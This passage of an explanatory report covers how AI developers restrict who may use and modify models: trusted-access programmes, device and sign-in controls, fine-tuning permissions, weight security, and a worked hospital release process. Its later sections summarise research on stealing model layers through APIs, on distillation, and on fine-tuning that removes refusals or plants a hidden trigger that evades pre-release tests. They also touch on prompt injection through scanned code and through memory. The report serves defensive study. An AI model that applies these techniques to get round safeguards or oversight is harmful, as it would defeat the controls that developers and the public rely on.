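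| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and details of work the Red Team tier does not allow |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to apply under an invented name, but they are little help in judging what an applicant with genuine ID intends to do.

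Red Team Access requires evidence of the applicant's work as well as its identity. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team must supply evidence of its security programme, the name of its leader, and its approximate size.

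The company's team must also confirm that someone with authority over each system will approve every test in advance. A reviewer cannot check this promise at the time of the application. Other evidence is easier to check, and for this Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certificate issuers. It usually doesn't consider a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot sufficient.

Anthropic decides on applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. An organisation does not qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most grid operators only need to defend their systems. In October Anthropic also published reasons it might refuse an organisation at any tier. These include a main business other than defence, a risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access, and customers that are mostly military, intelligence or police agencies. An honest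 applicant may therefore be refused because of its location or customers.

The user limits restrict how many people in each organisation can leak access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, the invented rate used earlier, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance of at least one leak that year, and one with 75 users has about a 7% chance. The limits do not cap the total number of users across the programme. If 200 organisations each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access and about five would leak it every year.

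Anthropic enforces the limits in software. Each of an organisation's administrators on the developer platform counts towards its total. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses programme access in all its *workspaces*, the separate areas for its projects, until it is back within the limit. Counting administrators closes a gap like the one in the hospital example, where the administrator could not query the model but could create an account that did.

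Defense Access is less restrictive. On a Team plan, which is for smaller groups, approval covers every user, so an accountant gets the same reduced safeguards as a security analyst. Larger organisations can assign access by role or workspace, and Anthropic advises them not to give it to staff who don't do security work.

Rejected applicants may try again after seven days. This helps an honest firm that forgot a document, but it also gives a dishonest one a chance to improve its application. An impostor has to keep passing the identity check and needs another convincing set of documents to apply under a new name.

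Users approved at any tier still may not use the models for some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Conditions on accounts, devices and networks

Anthropic also requires applicants to secure the accounts and machines their staff will use to access the models. The table matches these conditions with the threats they can reduce. Anthropic does not give a separate reason for every condition, so some of the matches are inferences.

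| Condition | Where it applies | Threat it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in with more than one factor | All tiers | A thief who has only a password |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Upper two tiers now; Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | A fake login page that captures a password and a one-time code |
| API keys that last at most seven days | Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Months of use by someone who finds a leaked key |
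| Accounts on the company's own email domain | Upper two tiers | A former employee who keeps access through a personal account |
| Devices under the organisation's control | Upper two tiers | Use from an infected or unknown computer |
| Limits on outbound network traffic | Upper two tiers | Data leaving the organisation, or an attack tool reaching the wrong system |
| Background checks | Upper two tiers | An insider whose history should have ruled them out |
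| Single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | Specialized Access | Forgotten accounts, and malware that takes over a user's session |
| Data retention | All tiers, with exemptions | Misuse that becomes visible only across many requests |

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. Anyone who copies an ordinary key can use it from another computer, and developers sometimes publish keys by accident along with their code. If a key expires after seven days, a leak can't continue beyond that, but someone with a single dangerous question will have asked it well before then.

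On 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting API keys and start requiring phishing-resistant sign-in. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with *Workload Identity Federation*, in which the platform running a customer's program issues a signed statement of the program's identity, and the program exchanges that statement for a temporary token. According to AppSec Adventures' *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026), a program should renew its token two minutes before expiry and must renew it by 30 seconds before expiry.

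With short-lived tokens, developers have no permanent key to leave in their code, and a copied token soon stops working. An intruder who controls the customer's server can still request new tokens. The customer has to detect that intrusion, because the provider sees only requests from the approved program on the approved machine.

Anthropic's published conditions for the upper tiers appear inconsistent. It asks applicants to declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but its setup instructions require them to turn off API keys in the workspaces that use the programme. Both conditions could apply if the declaration concerns keys elsewhere in the organisation. Otherwise, the setup instructions are stricter.

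Anthropic can automatically check settings such as key expiry, and it keeps a workspace inactive until the settings meet its requirements. Other conditions depend more on what the organisation declares. It must attest that it runs background checks and controls its devices, but a signed statement is weaker evidence than an inspection, and background checks vary greatly in what they cover.

Data retention lets Anthropic's staff investigate when automatic monitoring flags an account. In June Anthropic began keeping traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some organisations in the verification programme are exempt from retention. The exemption protects confidential information, such as an unpatched flaw in a bank's software, but it removes the records an investigator would use.

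Anthropic's proposed compromise, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer by default. That could work well against a rogue employee, but it is weaker against a company whose managers approve of the misuse, since they would be reviewing their own organisation.

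Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to models, does not yet support human review of safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore withholds the programme from most Bedrock customers, so they cannot use Bedrock to reach the same model with less monitoring. Currently, only organisations exempt from data retention, whose requests Anthropic does not keep, can use the programme through Bedrock.

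### Tying access to a physical device

A user can read a password or a one-time code aloud to someone else. A *hardware security key*, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to it wirelessly, prevents this by proving the user's identity without revealing a reusable secret.

When a user registers the device with a website, the device creates a pair of related numbers. The device keeps the private number, and the website stores the public one. At each sign-in, the website sends a new random challenge, and the browser adds the address of the site the user is visiting. When the user touches the device, it signs the combined message with the private number, and the website checks the signature with the public number.

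Google Cloud recommends hardware keys for the most powerful administrator accounts and calls them the strongest available defence against account takeover. If a fake login page collects a signature from a key, that signature will fail at the real site because the fake page has the wrong address. Signing in also requires touching the key, which a remote attacker cannot do.

However, phishing-resistant sign-in does not always tie an account to one physical device. *Passkeys*, which many people use, rely on the same method but can synchronise across a person's phone and computers. A synchronised passkey resists fake login pages, but someone who takes over the account that stores it may be able to use it on a new device. To confirm that a particular physical key is present, an owner has to require a type that users cannot copy.

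A hardware key can work in any computer, whereas *device attestation* provides evidence about the computer itself. Many business laptops have a security chip containing a private number that the chip does not release. As the laptop starts, its software stores a fingerprint of each component in the chip as it loads that component. When a server sends a challenge, the chip uses the private number to sign a reply containing those fingerprints. The server checks that the signature belongs to a registered machine and that the fingerprints match approved software.

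This check can reveal that someone has altered the startup software, but it may miss a malicious program that the user opens later. To detect that, the organisation needs malware protection and repeated checks of the machine's condition.

When an organisation applying to Anthropic attests that it controls its devices, it is describing its own practices. Device attestation, by contrast, is a technical proof about one machine, produced by that machine's security chip. Anthropic requires controlled or managed devices in its upper tiers, but a company could manage its laptops without checking a chip's signature before each session.

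Neither method covers what happens after sign-in. A website usually gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that keeps the user signed in from one click to the next. Malware that copies the token may let an attacker continue the session on another computer, unless the server ties the token to the original device. Cloudflare's *Mind the gap* warns that an attacker who hijacks a single sign-on session can reach every application behind it. It proposes a separate authentication check, so that the hijacked session is not enough to gain access.

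Short time limits help with the simpler problem of an unattended laptop with an open session. But they don't stop an approved person from signing in with the right key and laptop and typing questions for someone else, or from renting out a verified account and completing the sign-in whenever the renter needs it. Device checks make renting out an account harder because the account holder has to keep taking part, but companies need monitoring to catch the misuse that these checks don't prevent.

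### Services that keep customers away from the model

A security firm often works for other companies, so approving the firm does not determine what its customers may do. Anthropic limits approval to an organisation's own security work unless the organisation obtains separate permission for each service or product it offers.

In a *managed service*, the firm's staff use the model on a customer's behalf. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or a corrected program, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. A dishonest customer would therefore have to persuade the staff to do something harmful. Anthropic asks for a security contact and the name of the company officer who takes responsibility.

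A *constrained product* replaces the staff with software. Customers can start a fixed task but cannot direct the model or read its raw output. For example, a customer might press a button to scan a program and receive a list of suggested corrections. An *unconstrained product* is any other product customers use, such as a chat window where they can prompt the model.

In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It now also accepts constrained products for Defense Access, if data retention is on. It does not yet accept unconstrained products at any tier. A firm that serves customers without permission can lose its place in the programme.

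Anthropic bases this order on how much control the customer has. It considers direct access the riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards a harmful task. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific result, such as a security alert.

Anthropic uses this approach in its product Claude Security, which scans code with Mythos. The user chooses a codebase and receives, for each flaw, its category, its severity, the model's confidence and a suggested fix. A person must approve every fix. If the user opens another tool to work on a fix, that tool runs whichever models the organisation already has, so access to the scanner does not give general access to Mythos.

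This interface is much more tightly constrained than the mathematics chatbot described earlier, which depended on GPT-3 following a pattern. The product's developer decides which instructions reach the model and which parts of its answer reach the customer, so a customer has nowhere to enter a request for an exploit.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the code that a customer submits is free-form text and may contain hidden instructions, so the product has to restrict the model's actions as well as the customer's options. Second, the list of serious flaws that helps an owner repair a program is just as useful to an attacker who submits someone else's code. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a scanner for code that the customer owns, but enforcing that condition is harder than checking who is signed in. It is especially hard for public code, because anyone may legitimately want to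 make such code safer.

Whether a constrained product protects the public therefore depends on what it returns. A scanner that reports the location and severity of a flaw gives away much more than a system that blocks an attack and sends only an alert, even though the scanner's user never interacts with the model directly.

### Access for life scientists

Legitimate work and misuse also overlap in biology, where a scientist designing a viral shell to deliver a gene therapy may need the same skills as someone designing a dangerous virus. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to a weaker model.

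Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards adapted to research and development. Anthropic developed it with the US government and enrolled a small group at first. By November both verification programmes were taking applications.

Each programme adjusts the safeguards only in its own field, following the principle of least privilege. A penetration tester in the cybersecurity programme, for example, is still subject to the normal biology safeguards. An organisation that needs both cybersecurity and life sciences access has to justify both.

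OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* has a similar purpose, but it is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before giving its researchers a less restricted service. Considering biosafety makes sense because some of the danger comes from how researchers handle viruses in the laboratory, which account protections such as hardware keys don't affect.

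### Trusted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing. It announced the programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on complex programming tasks for hours or days. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. These measures could also interrupt honest security work, so the company offered verified users a way to reduce the interruptions.

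Researchers who needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. All trusted users still had to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. Anthropic's rules for its Red Team tier more explicitly allow authorized teams to build offensive tools, though the two companies' rules date from different stages of their programmes.

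OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 companies that had signed up to support the programme by April, most of them banks and technology or security firms. OpenAI also gave government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Unlike the banks, these testers needed access to find out where the safeguards fail.

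OpenAI has continued to build specialised security models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic used in its comparisons for Fable 5.2. OpenAI says in its announcements that access should increase with trust, validation and safeguards. Anthropic's current rules follow similar principles but are easier to assess because they specify user limits, credentials and dates.

In April 2025 Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model that it would provide free to selected organisations, professionals and nonprofits for research. Google also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Customers who want to use Anthropic's cybersecurity programme there must link their Google project to an approved account and turn on data sharing with Anthropic, so that they can't use Google's service to bypass the approval process.

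### Access review in wider safety plans

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues discuss an access review that applies only to requests on dangerous subjects. Fable and Mythos divide users in much the same way, though an unapproved user of Fable may get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Both designs depend on recognising the dangerous subject. If a classifier wrongly labels a request about a weapon as ordinary chemistry, the system never checks whether the user is approved. Anthropic's rules for applicants add details that DeepMind's proposal leaves to implementers, such as how many people an organisation may approve and how soon their keys expire.

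RAND's control on model interfaces (II.ACA-1) is also meant to reduce model theft. Vetting customers for harmful use does little to prevent theft, because checking a customer's cybersecurity credentials would not reveal a plan to distil the model. To make distillation harder, Anthropic has blocked new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of the model's reasoning. Some people had used this method to extract that reasoning.

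The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists staged release as an example of a safety measure. A developer might limit API access to vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights at first. Developers can choose among the code's examples, so it does not oblige a company to run a programme like Anthropic's. A company that does run one still has to decide what counts as adequate vetting, which could mean a two-day identity check or a months-long review with a government.

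## How permission to modify a model is controlled

Trusted access programmes mostly decide who may use a model. Permission to modify a model needs stricter rules than permission to use it, because a bad change can affect everyone who uses the model afterwards. Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) treat the two permissions separately in RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*. One of their controls limits a model's interfaces to authorized users. Another, in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, lets only people in approved roles start or alter the model's training.

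A bad change can also be hard to notice. Suppose the hospital's model reads 300 scans a day, and a change makes it miss one more finding in every 200 scans. That adds about 45 missed findings a month, but the doctors who check its drafts expect some misses and may see nothing unusual. The query logs would not help either, since they would contain only ordinary requests from approved clinicians.

How far a change to a model reaches, and how easily the owner can reverse it, depends on the route used to make it. The routes below are listed from the shallowest, which only add text to a conversation, to the deepest, which change the weights.

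### Feedback and stored memory

Ordinary users often have limited permission to modify an assistant. Many assistants keep a *memory*, a set of notes that the software adds to later conversations. Users can usually add or delete their own notes without approval, and each note affects only its owner.

Shared memory needs more control. If the hospital's assistant kept notes for a whole department, one false note about a scanner could affect every colleague's patients. The hospital would need to record who added each note and let someone responsible delete it. A document might also contain a hidden instruction to save a note. If the assistant followed it, the prompt injection could affect later conversations.

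User ratings, such as a thumbs-up, change a model only if the developer trains on them, so the staff who choose the training data decide whether ratings have any effect. Developers commonly use ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the main model. Someone who tampers with the reward model can therefore change what the main model learns. A user can delete a saved memory in seconds, but a developer cannot simply remove the effect of one person's ratings from trained weights, and may have to return to an earlier version or train again.

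### System prompts and filters

The company that builds an app normally writes its system prompt, and a model's provider writes the prompt for its own chatbot. An edit to a system prompt takes effect almost immediately and requires no training, so it can skip the tests that a company runs on new models. xAI, for example, has had to reverse unauthorized changes to its chatbot's prompt.

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of testable security requirements. Its chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires owners to keep prompts in version control, which stores each past version and its author, and to have someone approve an edit before it goes live. Owners can undo an edit by restoring the previous version, but this does not change the answers users have already received.

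OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts on its platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 30 November 2026 as the end date for this feature and told developers to move the text into their own application code. Once moved, the prompts are reviewed by a second programmer only if the company requires that review for its code.

Providers normally control the main filters, and customers may be able to adjust some settings. Changing a filter does not change the model. If a filter blocks answers with a danger score above 0.5, raising the limit to 0.9 lets through answers that score between 0.5 and 0.9, but tests of the model alone would give the same results. OWASP therefore calls for security tests that include the filters. It also calls for rollbacks to restore the weights, settings and filters together, since a filter adjusted for a new model may work badly with the old one.

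### Fine-tuning services

When a customer orders fine-tuning, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, trains a separate copy of the model that only the customer can use. A bad change therefore affects the customer's users but not the public.

The customer's administrators normally decide which employees may start a training job. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises giving these jobs their own role and describes how to run them on a network with no internet connection. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* documentation lists commands for granting and removing permissions on a saved version of a tuned model, so a customer can control who can use that version separately from who can train it.

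Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The tuning service records each job and gives the resulting model a version number, so a customer can undo a change by sending requests to an earlier version. It can also evaluate the model automatically after training, but this is optional, so a customer who wants a test before every release has to enforce that rule itself.

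In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues worry that fine-tuning could add dangerous abilities to a model without oversight, or weaken its safeguards. For tighter control, they suggest that customers could send their data to a team at the provider, which would train and test the model before returning it. They think screening the data automatically is difficult because attackers can disguise a harmful dataset in more ways than a harmful request, and even innocent-looking examples can weaken refusals.

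The proposal would burden honest customers, who would have to wait for the team and show it their data. A hospital might not be allowed to send patient records.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service. From 2 July, only organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could start new jobs, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to.

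Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes one of them in the first days of that month would normally have less than two weeks to use the result.

The closure surprised some developers. In April a customer noticed that OpenAI recommended replacing a tuned model with a GPT-5 model, which customers could not fine-tune. *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), an answer from OpenAI's developer forum, confirmed this and added that fine-tuning itself was not going away. OpenAI announced the closure 15 days later. Its notice gives dates but no reason, so the decision is not evidence that the company found fine-tuning too dangerous. The notice covers only self-serve tuning and does not rule out private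 arrangements with individual customers.

Google still offers tuning to its cloud customers, and its instructions use a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as the example. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the company's simpler interface for developers has had no tunable model since May 2025, though Google planned to restore the feature.

Anthropic let customers fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced a trial in 2024, and AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced general availability that November. Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere, wrote in 2026 that this was still the only supported way to fine-tune a Claude model and that no later Claude model could be fine-tuned. Shankaran's account is weaker evidence than a current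 statement from Anthropic or Amazon would be.

These rules matter much less for models whose weights anyone can download. Together AI, a hosting company, lists the models its customers can fine-tune and takes requests for others. A customer it refused could download an open model and train it on their own machines.

### Direct access to the weights

At a company that keeps its weights private, only a few engineers and automated systems normally have access to the files. Anyone who can overwrite these files can change almost anything about the model without leaving a trace in the prompt history or the fine-tuning service's records. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises owners to keep weights on secure servers instead of employees' own devices. RAND's *Deploy* recommends a central inventory of the models in use and regular backups, which can reverse an alteration but not a theft.

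In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for its model weights and the systems around them. They include *two-party authorization*, which requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

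Two-party authorization only restrains people who have to go through it. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably could not withstand spies at the cloud companies that host its weights. Such spies might reach the files without anyone at Anthropic approving it, though the post doesn't report a theft.

### Roles and model groups in OpenSearch

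OpenSearch is open-source search software that can also run machine learning models. OpenSearch's *Model access control* describes two standard roles.

| Operation | Read-only access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| View models, tasks and their statistics | Yes | Yes |
| Start a machine learning task | No | Yes |
| Delete a model | No | Yes |

Versions of a model belong to a *model group*, and the group's owner decides who can access it. Everyone on the system can access a public group, only the owner and administrators can access a private group, and a restricted group is open to the owner, administrators, and users who have one of the roles assigned to it. In OpenSearch's example, Alice, an analyst, and Bob, who works in human resources, both have full access to the machine learning features, but if Alice restricts her group to analysts, Bob cannot use her model.

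Anyone who needs to start tasks must have full access, which also lets them delete models, so the hospital could not reproduce its table of permissions with these two roles alone. *Hidden models* more cleanly separate using a model from changing it. Only a top-level administrator can inspect or change a hidden model, and everyone else can only send it inputs and receive its predictions.

Model access control in OpenSearch is off by default. Administrators have to enable a security plugin and turn on the control, and must also assign roles if they want restricted groups. If they miss a step, every model is open to everyone on the system. RAND's *Access Controls* repeats the usual advice to deny access unless a rule allows it. OpenSearch's sample command turns the control on with a temporary setting that a full restart clears. An administrator who copied it could lose the protection during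 routine maintenance, one of the situations that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access checks to cover.

### Second approvals, signatures and separate systems

Roles determine who may make a change, but someone still has to judge whether the change is good. OWASP requires someone other than the requester to authorize a fine-tuning run, which applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duties to training.

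However, OWASP places this requirement at the highest of its three levels, which is for systems such as critical infrastructure. It recommends at least the second level for most live systems. A company could therefore meet the second level while letting one engineer start a training run alone, even though changing a system prompt would require a review. The trained model would still have to pass safety tests before release.

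A *model registry* is a catalogue of the versions an owner has approved, with details such as who authorized each one, what data it was trained on and where it may run. To link each entry to the right file, software calculates a *checksum*, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. Before a server loads the model, it recalculates the checksum and checks the signature. It rejects the file if the checksum doesn't match or the signature is invalid.

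A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the file since the owner signed it, but not that the model is safe, because an owner can also sign an unsafe model.

Owners also separate *development* systems, where engineers experiment, from *production* systems, which serve real users. RAND recommends isolating the training environment, and OWASP says development and production should not share a registry or a store of prompts. If only an automated release system can put a model into production, a developer cannot replace the live model by mistake, and neither can someone who has stolen the developer's login.

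Good records make it easier to find changes that bypassed these controls. RAND recommends backing up logs in a form that nobody can edit, so that an administrator who makes an improper change cannot also erase the evidence. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, suggests measuring the percentage of models that received undocumented changes.

### One change, from request to release

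Suppose the hospital's model often misses collapsed lungs in images from a new scanner, so the developer asks to fine-tune it on 4,000 recent scans. The process below combines OWASP's requirements with the hospital's division of roles, and the numbers are invented.

| Step | Normal procedure | How one dishonest employee could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer describes the change, the data and the planned tests | The developer mislabels some of the scans |
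| Permission to train | A radiologist approves the run | An administrator creates a second account and uses it to approve their own request |
| Training | An isolated system trains a test copy and records a checksum of the data | The checksum matches, because the false labels were there from the start |
| Testing | Software tries the model on 1,000 scans that the developer has never seen, and blocks it if it scores too low | A manager with the power to override a failed test gives a false reason for doing so |
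| Signing | The release system checks the approvals, signs the model and adds it to the registry | Someone who controls the signing key signs a different file |
| Release | One ward uses the model for two weeks, and the old version returns if errors rise | A fault in a rare diagnosis causes too few errors to notice |
| Rollback | An engineer can quickly restore an earlier version | The engineer restores a version with a known flaw, whose signature is still valid |

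The hospital can fix several of these weaknesses. It can require a second approval for new accounts and require two people to override a failed test. It can also mark flawed versions as withdrawn in the registry and have servers check whether a version has been withdrawn as well as checking its signature.

The false labels are harder to stop. Suppose the developer has mislabelled 40 of the 4,000 scans, and the radiologist inspects 100 at random before approving the run. The chance that the sample contains none of the 40 is about 36%. Inspecting 300 would reduce this to about 4% but take three times as long. Even a radiologist who found a false label might assume it was an honest mistake.

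The tests might also miss the problem. If the false labels concern a condition that appears in only two of the 1,000 test scans, the model could get both wrong and lose 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. The hospital could set a separate pass mark for that condition, but it would need many more examples of it to tell sabotage from an ordinary error.

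## What controlled experiments show

Researchers have tested what people can do through interfaces that are working as designed. The testers usually have an ordinary account and break no access rule. Their results show how much an owner lets someone do by approving them, which the published rules of a trusted access programme do not show.

### Rebuilding simple models from their answers

In the hospital's table of permissions, clinicians cannot see the model's raw scores because exact scores help someone copy the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) measured how much they help. Amazon and BigML let customers train a model and then send it queries. The researchers trained models on public data in their own accounts and tried to rebuild them from the answers alone. This took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most about 35 minutes.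 Each copy matched the original on every input they tested. BigML charged roughly $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, so even 4,013 queries would have cost about $20 at most.

The copying was cheap because the services returned precise confidence scores. One of the models was a logistic regression, which calculates a probability as

1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where x is the list of input numbers, w holds one weight for each input, and β is a constant. A model with 20 inputs therefore has 21 unknown numbers. Each exact probability gives one equation in those unknowns, so 21 answers are normally enough to solve for all of them.

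The researchers also tested a defence that hides the scores and returns only the predicted category. They could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These models were tiny by current standards. A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can recover them all by solving a short list of equations.

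### Recovering one layer of a language model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer turns a list of numbers representing the text so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's *width*. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those ways to find the width, and can then calculate the last layer.

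In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested extraction attacks on commercial models with OpenAI's permission. They recovered the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the width, at a cost of about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to do it in order to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

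The recovered layer was nearly identical to the real one, except for a change of coordinates that the researchers proved no set of answers can reveal. But it was a small part of the model. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They were more concerned that someone might extend the method to other layers. No one appears to have done so, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues on mathematical grounds that the outputs do not contain the information the same method would need to recover deeper layers.

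Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. For under $1,000, they measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo as between 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and they suspected that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement. They saw no need for providers to close the leak, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

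### How providers narrowed their interfaces

The recovery depended on two settings that OpenAI and Google offered to any API customer. One returned *log-probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of its top few tokens. The other, *logit bias*, let the customer make chosen tokens more or less likely, which is useful for blocking unwanted words. Having both settings made the attack about ten times cheaper than having only one.

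OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. A customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, describes what seems to be part of the change: logit bias still affected which tokens the model produced, but no longer affected the log-probabilities returned. Separating logit bias from the returned log-probabilities let OpenAI keep a feature that honest customers used, and OpenAI still documents it for some models.

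The researchers had also considered limiting how many of these queries a customer could send about any one prompt. Because an attacker could use many accounts, the provider would have to pool everyone's queries to enforce the limit, which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

The most recent test, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), assumes a much narrower interface. The researchers used only the log-probability of each token the model produced and the time it took to respond. They tried to estimate the width of 32 open models, whose true dimensions they could check. Their estimates were off by 23% on average, but were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Response times helped them estimate the number of layers and the total number of weights, but for models with more than 3 billion weights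 those estimates were off by about half on average.

They conclude that current interfaces still leak, but getting a rough but useful estimate of a model's dimensions took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. The median was about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. They did not recover any weights. The largest model they tested had 30 billion weights. They also ran the models themselves, so the method may work less well against a busy commercial service whose response times vary.

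### Copying abilities through distillation

A competitor may not care about a model's exact weights if it can train another model to do the same work. Distillation requires only useful answers, which a provider cannot remove from the interface.

Some providers hide a model's detailed reasoning and show customers a summary, partly because the reasoning makes good training material. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model could still learn a significant amount from commercial models' summaries.

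Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that slightly alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Earlier tests had assumed that the copyist trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues let the copyist give more weight to the most informative answers, without asking any new questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, this raised the copy's accuracy by roughly 50% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 30%). Defences that had looked strong in earlier tests were considerably weaker against this copyist. They treat their result as a minimum because a real copyist could also ask follow-up questions or combine several methods.

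The design of the interface affects these results. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) compares a plain question-and-answer interface with one that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply. It points out that previous studies tested defences against a copyist who sends each prompt only once, and not against more determined ones.

Monitoring has a similar difficulty. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query from someone copying a model can look ordinary, so the provider has to look for patterns across many requests. Experiments on distillation mostly use small models and mathematics problems with known answers, so they do not show how well dangerous abilities would transfer. But companies have reported large copying campaigns against their services.

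### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

Someone with permission to fine-tune a model can make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, at a cost of less than $0.20. They then sent the tuned model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the most harmful score was 1.8% before tuning and 88.8% after. The tuned model complied with kinds of requests that were not in its training examples.

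The researchers also trained the model on two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, without intending to weaken its safeguards. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with the other. An honest developer at the hospital could therefore damage a model's safeguards by accident, and an authorization check would not prevent it because the developer is allowed to change the model.

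OpenAI screened training data in 2023, but its system flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples in the largest test set. The company's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the answers. GPT-4 flagged them all, which shows that much better screening was possible at the time. But none of the three flagged another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and training on those ten still raised the model's share of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

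Qi and colleagues tried two further defences:

- Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones reduced harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far above the original 1.8%.
- Testing the model after training could miss a hidden trigger. One tuned model answered only 4.2% of the test requests harmfully, but 63.3% when the requests included a phrase that the researchers had taught it.

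The second result is a problem for the release procedure described earlier, in which software tests a new model before anyone signs it, because a dishonest developer who knows the trigger has an advantage over testers who don't know it.

### Newer tests of screening

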